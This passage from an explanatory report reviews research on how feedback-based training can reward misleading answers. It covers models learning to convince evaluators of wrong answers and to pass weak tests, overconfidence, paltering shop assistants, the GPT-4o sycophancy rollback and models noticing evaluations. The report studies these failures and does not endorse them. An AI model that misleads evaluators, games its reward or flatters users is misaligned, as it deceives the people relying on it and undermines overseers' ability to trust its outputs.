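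The team tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. Then 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the model's answers to 250 questions from before and after PPO, without knowing which version had written them. They had the passage in front of them but only three minutes to decide. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The team had hired 45 people and dropped those who did badly in a trial, especially those who simply agreed with the model.

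A parallel experiment used programming problems. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Students in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests, so the training reward approximated their checks by using the two easiest tests in each problem's full set. To count as correct, a program had to pass the full set, which averaged 34 tests.

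| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. If about half the answers were right both before and after training, these figures imply that the share of wrong answers the evaluators accepted rose by about 22 percentage points, while the share of right answers they accepted fell by about ten. A general gain in polish, as in the example above, would not explain why they accepted fewer right answers.

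The evaluators kept trying, using the full three minutes for both versions. Even so, the error rate rose for 71% of them when the model was trained with the task-specific reward and for 76% when it was trained with the general one. In their comments, they described the trained model's wrong arguments as more consistent and better supported, though some of the support was invented. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests the students wrote.

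Wen and colleagues also trained the model by rewarding correct answers and had people judge 160 of the questions again. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong answers grew much less than before. This training did not reward the model for arguing well about the stories, so its arguments stayed unconvincing and the evaluators often said they were unsure.

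### What a second team found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, tried to build on this work and found that its training setup was unusual. Neither reward model received the story when scoring answers, so it could score an argument only by how it sounded. The policy received only the first 482 tokens of each story, and GPT-4o rated 86–88% of these excerpts as insufficient to answer the question. When they reran the training, the policy learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

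The researchers then gave the full story to both the reward model and the policy, switched to Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Training against a general reward model now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the new model and prompts but without the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the stories.

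Chandna and colleagues regard the missing text as a bug. Wen's team told them the omission was deliberate, since real raters can't read a long article for every answer either. Many can't, but Wen's paper presents its training as standard practice, and a developer who wanted correct answers about a document would not normally withhold most of it from the model.

The human result survives this critique, because the evaluators did have the passages and still accepted more wrong answers after training. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know how often raters given three minutes would accept the 28% of answers that the improved model still got wrong. They also didn't redo the task-specific and programming runs, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts were cut short. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive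 to mislead. Wen's experiment is good evidence of what happens when a reward can't reflect the facts, but it is little evidence of how often rewards in ordinary training have this problem, and the measured effect is probably too large.

### Confidence in place of accuracy

A rater who can't check a claim may go by how confident it sounds. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this by having crowd-workers judge summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by several models. One group marked ten kinds of error and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors and misreadings of the source text also lowered it, but much less.

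The crowd-workers also had trouble judging accuracy separately from an answer's other qualities. When the researchers included answers to a different prompt, the workers rated them as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Apparently, once they had decided that an answer was bad, they expected to find errors in it.

In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the models write either cautiously or assertively. They then checked 300 examples for each kind of error. The crowd-workers missed factual errors that the researchers found, especially in assertive answers. The crowd-workers also thought the cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

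Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68. This correlation doesn't prove that people reward assertiveness for its own sake, because better answers may also sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which was trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, was more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality. They call this finding preliminary. The two models differ in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

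Reward models show a similar preference more directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from a public reward-model benchmark and added a stated confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer. When the two answers were identical, the reward models consistently scored the one with the higher number above the other, whether the answer was good or bad. Giving the worse answer a high number and the better answer a low one made the models rate the worse answer above the better one much more often. Ordinary comparison data rarely contain such numbers, so the models had probably learned a broader link between sounding confident and being the preferred answer.

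Models trained with PPO or DPO also stated higher confidence than the supervised models they came from. Leng and colleagues propose two ways to counter this. One trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The other changes the reward during PPO to

r + 2 × (r − r̄) × (s − 0.5)

where r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer one point above average gains 0.8 points if the model says it is 90% sure, and loses 0.8 if it says 10%. For an answer one point below average, the signs are reversed.

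Both methods brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy than ordinary PPO did, across two models and six sets of questions. On school mathematics, the first method cut a Llama model's average gap between confidence and accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, with slightly more correct answers. Neither method requires fact-checking, which makes them cheap but also limits them. Both treat a high-scoring answer as a good one, so if raters believe a convincing error, the methods teach the model to state it confidently.

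### Why probabilities lose their meaning

A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% chance are right 70% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The model's probabilities for the answer letters matched its accuracy closely before fine-tuning but much less closely afterwards, even though it had become more truthful on TruthfulQA.

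This can happen even if raters never make a mistake. Suppose that on a certain kind of question the model gives answer A a 70% chance, and A is indeed right 70% of the time. Text prediction keeps it there, because its loss is lowest when probabilities match frequencies. Now suppose training pays one point for each right answer. If p is the probability of giving answer A, the average reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)

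which is highest when p is 1. The penalty for drifting from the starting model holds p back, but β = 3 still moves it from 70% to 89%, and A is right no more often than before. GPT-4's loss of calibration is therefore weak evidence that its raters were misled.

Preference training often worsens calibration, but not always. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one Mistral model and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the original and the supervised version were better calibrated. DPO also had the worst calibration of the methods compared in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025). But *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen3 models of every size tested were better calibrated after fine-tuning than before.

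Developers can also correct some of a model's misplaced confidence later. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured an average gap of 21 percentage points between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy, and reduced it to 7 with guidance from a smaller model trained only to predict text.

### Claims that ignore what the model knows

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant whose users could check almost nothing. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for its truth. In a simulated shop, users saw only prices, while the assistant had a table of product features that could be incomplete. For the cheapest product, the researchers varied what the table contained about the feature the user wanted, and measured how often the assistant claimed the product had that feature.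 They tested a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning aimed at users' immediate satisfaction.

| The feature in the assistant's table | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not listed | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To estimate what a model believed, Liang and colleagues asked it a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it gave its answer. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between this probability and what the model claims. The index is near 0 when claims follow beliefs and near 1 when the two are unrelated. A model that systematically lied would also score near 0, because its claims would be negatively correlated with its beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still had the facts but had become less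 committed to reporting them. The evidence is indirect, since a multiple-choice probability is only a rough measure of belief, and a model that had picked up a habit of saying yes would also score high.

More than 80% of the trained model's answers received the top satisfaction rating. Some of its most harmful answers misled users without stating anything false. This is called paltering, as when an adviser praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. In a regression on how well users' purchases turned out, the harm associated with paltering nearly doubled after training, and paltering became the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language in the study.

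The shop is an extreme case. The reward depended only on immediate satisfaction, so a buyer's later disappointment could not lower it. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, misleading language increased by only about 8–10%, compared with 27–58% in the shop. An AI judge labelled the answers behind these figures. When people labelled such answers, they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance.

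### Misled without being flattered

Wen's evaluators wanted to find the right answer, and were paid to, but got it wrong. Sycophancy can't explain their mistakes, because they had no stake in the stories and the model had no opinion of theirs to repeat.

Showing raters the truth and asking them to rate again could help tell the two failures apart. A rater who was misled should change the rating, while one who likes being agreed with might not. Asking raters to put accuracy before agreement could reduce sycophancy, but it would do little for those already trying to be accurate.

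The two can also occur together. Some of the crowdworkers who chose a sycophantic answer over a correction probably shared the misconception, and Liang's shop assistant misled buyers by telling them what they hoped to hear.

### What sources, time and expertise change

To check facts, raters need both the source and enough time to read it. Wen's evaluators had the passage but too little time to read it all, since most people would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens. The people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, but the paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that these raters did not have the full text of the story. The readers who determined QuALITY's correct answers had both the full text and enough time to read it.

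The reward model also needs the source document. Without it, the reward model can't learn why raters rejected an answer, however carefully they checked. Accuracy jumped to 72% when Chandna and colleagues restored the text, which suggests that the reward model's access to it matters a great deal. But they restored it to the reward model and the policy at the same time, so their experiment can't separate the two effects.

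Hosking and colleagues' checks showed that experts notice more errors. In Wu and Aji's comparison, experts preferred short correct answers to long false ones, unlike the crowd. Hosking and colleagues recommend using a selected pool of trained raters with an incentive to be accurate, or carefully combining several people's judgements. However, screening and bonuses did not protect Wen's evaluators, perhaps because neither gave them more time.

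Tools help only if they test what matters. The programming students could run code, but they relied on a few simple tests, and the training reward had taught the model to pass tests of that kind. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but was little better than guessing on the model Wen's team had trained. When Wen's team instead rewarded programs for passing the full set of tests, the model wrote more correct programs, and the students' confidence better predicted whether their verdicts were right.

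## Feedback from live users: thumbs-up data and public votes

Wen's evaluators had the passage in front of them and a bonus for a correct verdict, but someone using a chatbot at home usually has neither. Developers still collect users' reactions because they are cheap and plentiful and come from the people the product is for. Some chat programs put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each answer or let users attach a heart. On public voting sites, visitors see two answers and vote for the better one.

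A paid rater compares two answers to the same prompt and follows written guidelines, while a user who presses thumbs-up has usually seen only one answer and can press for any reason. Most users never press anything. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one message in a thousand from Meta's AI assistant received a heart. The rest include excellent answers, useless ones and some that nobody finished reading.

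Users know things that a paid rater can't, such as what they meant by the question and whether the code ran. Han and colleagues argue for user feedback partly because paid annotators may not share everyday users' priorities. But people often ask because they don't know the answer, so they are poor judges of its accuracy. If the question is about their own poem or their own quarrel, they also have a stake in the answer. And they rate it right away. Suppose the speaker with the brain myth gives "What a brilliant hook!" a thumbs-up on the evening before the talk. That thumbs-up stays in the data even if a neurologist in the audience objects the next day.

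### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI explained the failure on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

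OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards, each with its own weight. These rewards include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also changed how the model handled memory of past conversations and added more recent data.

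The update did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of the experts who chat with each new model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its written rules discourage it, but none of its pre-launch evaluations measured it. The company weighed the experts' unease against the good test results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

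The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem. In such tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and patterns of use. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will get more of them whether its answers have improved or only become more pleasing.

OpenAI knows first-hand what it added, tested and decided, but it was more cautious about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that the changes to feedback, memory and data had each looked beneficial alone but may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. It believed that they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

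A small calculation shows how harmless-looking changes could combine in this way. Suppose the primary reward scores corrections 0.3 points above agreement, and 40% of the model's answers agree with the user's error before this stage of training. With β = 5, training cuts agreement to 13%. Now consider two changes:

- A thumbs reward, which scores agreement 0.5 points higher, gets 30% of the total weight. The combined reward still favours corrections by 0.06 points, and agreement falls to 33%.
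- New data shrink the primary reward's preference for corrections from 0.3 points to 0.1. Agreement falls to 29%.

With both changes, the combined reward is 0.08 points higher for agreement, and agreement rises to 50%. A developer who tested each change separately would have seen training still reduce sycophancy, though by less than it did without either change.

The numbers are invented, and OpenAI gave none of its own. It did not publish the weights or a comparison between the update and an otherwise identical model without the thumbs reward. The thumbs data are therefore a plausible but unproven cause.

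The programmer Simon Willison, who had found OpenAI's first statement thin, welcomed the explanation in a post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. He was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs data this way for the first time, since it had been collecting the data for years. He thought the company's biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the people who had talked to the model. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give testers' impressions more weight and let behaviour problems block a launch. Its list of improvements did not include stopping the use of thumbs as a reward.

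### An experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta trained versions of one model that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to users' reactions, a comparison missing from OpenAI's account. They chose heart reactions because these are clearly positive and correlated with continued use. Among new users, a ten-point higher share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

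The team trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would receive a heart. They then used it to score ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores closely predicted the changes in hearts that Meta had seen when it tried those versions on real users (a correlation of 0.95). However, the team warn that on its own the reward model would mainly capture positive tone.

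Next they trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on paid annotators' comparisons. The heart reward was weighted 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight of heart reward | Hearts | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
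|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase means about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The 9.7% figure has a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may have sent many.

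The answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The length of the answers changed by no more than 2%, and the team had made sure beforehand that the reward model had little preference for length. A developer can therefore keep one known bias out of a reward and still get another, here a preference for bubbly answers.

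The use of "bye" rose because users often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart as the average message. The word need not have any effect for this to happen. If people give hearts to two in a thousand messages at the end of a conversation and one in a thousand elsewhere, whatever the wording, and the assistant says "bye" only at the end, then messages with "bye" will get hearts twice as often as earlier messages. A reward model can easily learn from this to reward the word itself. The version with the strongest heart reward sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

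Paired comparisons partly protect against this error. Both answers in a pair follow the same conversation, so the user's good mood can't explain why one beat the other. With hearts and thumbs, the reward model has to learn how much of the reaction was due to the answer.

Users also tend not to give hearts to refusals, even correct ones, and the reward model sometimes gave lower scores to valid refusals. Filtering the data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward. The safety score still fell in both versions trained on hearts.

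The experiment supports part of OpenAI's suspicion. Adding a modest reward for users' reactions to the rewards from paid annotators changed the model's personality and lowered its score on what the annotators valued. The experiment doesn't show that the model endorsed more false beliefs, because Han and colleagues trained for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and didn't separately reward truthfulness or report a test of it.

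### How people rate advice that takes their side

Testing whether users reward sycophancy itself, and not only cheerfulness, requires experiments that vary agreement directly. Cheng, who also led *ELEPHANT*, ran three with a partly different team. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, first reports how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the act 47% of the time, excluding answers that took no clear position. The Decoder describes a case in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply said that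 visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read one answer that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with a model for eight turns. The sycophantic model in that experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. The table shows how much the sycophantic answers changed people's ratings on seven-point scales.

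| | Imagined conflict, varied tone | Imagined conflict, varied source | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the sycophantic answers higher, and they trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. They also became surer of themselves and less inclined to apologise. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical answer, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. This may be partly because the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Many participants still described the model that agreed with them as "objective" or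 "fair".

The first experiment also varied whether the answer sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. Neither significantly changed how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Participants trusted an answer less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A neutral tone or an AI label is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

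Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral answers as support. The higher ratings for endorsement may reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for praise, although a reward model trained on such ratings would learn to favor endorsement either way. In the live chats, nobody established who had been right, so some of the endorsement may have been fair. The study also measured intentions after a single session, not what people later did.

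People discussing their own conflicts preferred agreement, but no more strongly than people who only imagined a conflict. This doesn't settle whether people reward agreement more than outsiders do when judging answers to their own questions, because the study designs differ too much. Only people in the live chat could argue back, and they had eight chances to do so.

### How developers measure sycophancy now

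After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI began training its models against sycophancy as well as testing for it. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI gave the model conversations like those in ChatGPT, scored its answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of conversations, where a lower score is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests of the fast version, sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

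The fall is large, but OpenAI does not explain the scale of the offline score or state how common sycophancy was beforehand. A 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of answers to 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. Training against a score also teaches a model to avoid whatever the grader can detect. If the test grader misses the same kinds of flattery as the training grader, it will not detect any subtler flattery that remains. The measurements on real traffic are more reassuring because they come from a random sample of answers to users, though they too depend on a grader.

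The safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has sections on disallowed content, images and simulated mental-health conversations, but none on sycophancy. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated long conversations with difficult users to test for emotional reliance and other problems, and found the model safer than its predecessor. Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy, but a model can flatter a user's business plan without making the user emotionally reliant on the model.

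The GPT-6 Astra card also describes a better use of user feedback. OpenAI collected conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, then checked whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. The new model did both less often than its predecessor. OpenAI used the flags to select difficult questions and a separate check to determine whether the new answers were true, so users' taste for pleasant answers is less likely to distort the result.

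Anthropic includes sycophancy in its alignment assessments. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, it describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 but expresses a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, which dampen the user's enthusiasm. The company is therefore also watching for the opposite failure. A model that disparaged everything would score best on a test that only penalized agreement.

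Scores from staged conversations are less informative if the model can detect that the conversation is staged. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company offered little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model might well flatter less when it detects a test, which is another reason to prefer measurements on real traffic.

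### How public votes rank models

On Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Contrary Research, votes cast after the names are revealed don't count toward the ranking. Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from influencing the vote, but voters still see an answer's layout, length and friendliness, so developers who want a high rank have a reason to tailor those to voters.

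The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula but assigns a strength s to each model instead of a reward to each answer. Logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes.

In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, introduced a correction called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain that it adds four terms to the regression, for length, headings, bold text and lists:

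P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))]

Each z measures how much more of a feature A's answer has than B's, and each γ is the weight that voters as a whole appear to give that feature. For length, z starts from the difference in tokens divided by the two answers' total, so the same difference counts for more when the answers are short. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60, or 0.33.

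Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds, and A's answers are usually longer. If the length term accounts for 0.30 of that gap, the difference in strength accounts for the other 0.11, and A would be expected to win about 53% of the time at equal length. The regression can separate length from strength because length varies from vote to vote. If A does much worse when its answer is the shorter one, the regression attributes more of A's success to length.

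Style control changed the ranking. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Length had by far the largest effect, and Li and colleagues call the effects of Markdown secondary.

Other evaluations also correct for length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a regression to the choices of AlpacaEval's AI judge and uses it to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, OpenAI instead deducts a fixed 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.5's answers averaged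 3,818 characters, and its score fell further, from 57.2 to 51.8.

### Llama 4 Maverick and the control for tone

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score near the top of the Arena. An experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation earned that score. When LMArena added the version people could download, it ranked far lower. The original votes reflected what voters preferred, but developers who chose Maverick for its rank got a different model from the one voters had judged.

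The episode also showed that style control, which counts features such as headings and bold phrases, doesn't capture enthusiasm. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emojis and the tone of each answer, from very negative to very positive, to the regression. With these additions, Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental and Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which writes more soberly, rose.

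Length still mattered far more than headings, with a coefficient of 0.238 compared with 0.029. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit advantage on the rescaled measure of length would raise the chance of winning to 56%, and the same advantage in headings to just under 51%.

### What style control leaves in the ranking

All these corrections rely on votes that people happened to cast, not on experiments, so they can remove too much of the apparent effect of style as well as too little. If longer answers are often better because they explain more, the regression may attribute the benefit of the explanation to length. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be correct, and hope to run randomised trials. The platform's operators raise the same concern about tone, since positive answers may also be better.

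Style control largely misses flattery. Of the three answers to the speaker with the brain myth, the correction and "What a brilliant hook!" are about equally long and have no headings, bold text or lists, so the four style terms hardly distinguish them. The control for tone would penalize some of the effusive praise in the second. But it would miss a sober sentence that calls the ten per cent figure well established, as well as the support for unfair plans that some Arena voters reward.

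No term records whether an answer is true, either. Surge AI, which sells data from paid annotators and so has a commercial interest in the matter, describes an Arena vote for an answer that said a 9-inch round cake tin was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular tin has almost twice the area. Surge AI attributes the vote to the answer's confident look and argues that voters don't check facts. One vote is weak evidence about the rest, but the earlier experiments with raters give good reason to expect many like it.

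A ranking can still be informative when many of its votes are wrong, as long as the errors don't consistently favour the same model. Remeli and Hardt's *Correct Looks Better: Pairwise Comparisons Reveal Accuracy Rankings* compares rankings from pairwise preferences with rankings by accuracy on questions with known answers. Suppose model A is right 80% of the time and model B 60%, independently of each other, and that voters choose the correct answer 55% of the time when only one model is right and choose at random otherwise. A then wins 51% of the votes. With 10,000 votes, chance would move the result by about half a percentage point, so the better model would probably come out ahead.

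But A's lead in this example is only one point. If voters also liked B's manner enough to give it two extra points, B would rank higher despite being wrong twice as often. Style control would restore the order if voters liked B for its bullet points, but not if they liked it for telling them they were right.

The correction also changes only the leaderboard, not the votes. A reward model trained on those votes still learns the voters' tastes in full unless the developer corrects for them separately.

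## How truth, agreement and formatting trade off

A preference for agreement or bullet points does not have to make a model less truthful. If a user says that people use their whole brain, the model can agree and be truthful. If the user only asks what the hippocampus does, there is no opinion to agree with. Truth and agreement conflict when the user is wrong, such as when they claim that people use only 10% of their brain. Formatting is less of a concern, because a correction of that myth is just as true in bold type. How training affects one quality depends on which other qualities accompany it in the answers the model already gives.

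### A reward with three ingredients

A little algebra makes this precise. Give every answer a score for truth, agreement and length, collect the scores in a list x, and let the reward be a weighted sum of them, w·x. Suppose the scores of the starting model's answers are jointly Gaussian, meaning that each score, and any weighted sum of the scores, follows a bell curve. Let μ be the average scores and Σ the covariance matrix, a table with the covariance of every pair of scores. The density of the starting model's answers is then proportional to

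exp[−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The ideal solution of the training objective multiplies this by exp(β w·x). Completing the square turns the product into a constant times

exp[−½ (x − μ − βΣw)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ − βΣw)]

which is the same bell-shaped cloud in a new place. Training leaves the spread and the correlations alone and moves the averages by

shift = β × Σ × w

Each quality changes by β times its covariance with the reward. A quality can therefore increase even with no weight in the reward, because it tends to occur with something that has positive weight, and a heavily weighted quality can stay the same.

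Take prompts that contain a false belief. Let truth have a weight of 1, and agreement and length 0.5 each. Let the standard deviation be 0.3 for truth and 1 for the other two, as it might be if the starting model's answers differ little in accuracy but a lot in tone and length. Truth and agreement have a correlation of −0.6, so their covariance is −0.6 × 0.3 × 1 = −0.18. Length is uncorrelated with both. With β = 1, the shifts are:

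- Truth: 0.09 × 1 − 0.18 × 0.5 = 0
- Agreement: −0.18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.32
- Length: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

Truth doesn't change, even though it has twice the weight of anything else, because its own reward raises it by 0.09 and the reward for agreement lowers it by the same amount. The next table changes only the correlation between truth and agreement.

| Correlation | Truth | Agreement | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
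| −0.8 | −0.03 | +0.26 | +0.50 |
| −0.6 | 0 | +0.32 | +0.50 |
| −0.3 | +0.045 | +0.41 | +0.50 |
| 0 | +0.09 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| +0.6 | +0.18 | +0.68 | +0.50 |

Truth, agreement and formatting all rise whenever the correlation is above −0.6. The bottom row could describe prompts where the user is right, and the same reward for agreement doubles the gain in truth.

Developers can change the weights, for instance by penalising length or rewarding factual accuracy directly, but how much the starting model's answers vary matters as much. If their accuracy varied twice as much, with a standard deviation of 0.6 and the original correlation of −0.6, truth would rise by 0.18 and agreement by only 0.14.

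These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism, not to estimate its size in any real model. Answers are often simply true or false, so a bell curve describes truth poorly. The formula still holds approximately for any distribution when β is small, but it can fail when β is large. In examples by Shapira and colleagues, a few answers with extreme scores reverse the direction of the change.

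Rewarding length can also reduce the gain in truth when the two are uncorrelated. Suppose the user states no belief, so only truth and length matter, and a developer keeps the highest-reward answer out of 16. That answer's reward is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the reward were truth alone, truth would rise by 1.77 × 0.3, or 0.53. Once length has a weight of 0.5, the reward's standard deviation grows from 0.3 to 0.58, and truth rises by only 1.77 × 0.09/0.58, or 0.27. About half the gain is lost because many answers are chosen for their length. The same thing happens in reinforcement learning if the developer stops at a fixed distance from the starting model.

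### Models trained to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested what happens to accuracy when training changes only a model's manner. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models ranging from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. To make the training data, they took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers to sound warmer without changing the facts. They told GPT-4o to use the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend", according to the instructions printed in the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The models then learned to imitate the rewritten answers by supervised fine-tuning, without raters or a reward model.

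The team tested the models on trivia, TruthfulQA, medical exam questions and questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of plain questions, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. In the abstract, the team reports increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

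The researchers also added a personal remark, a false belief ("I think the answer is London") or both to the same questions.

| What the user adds | Extra errors in warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

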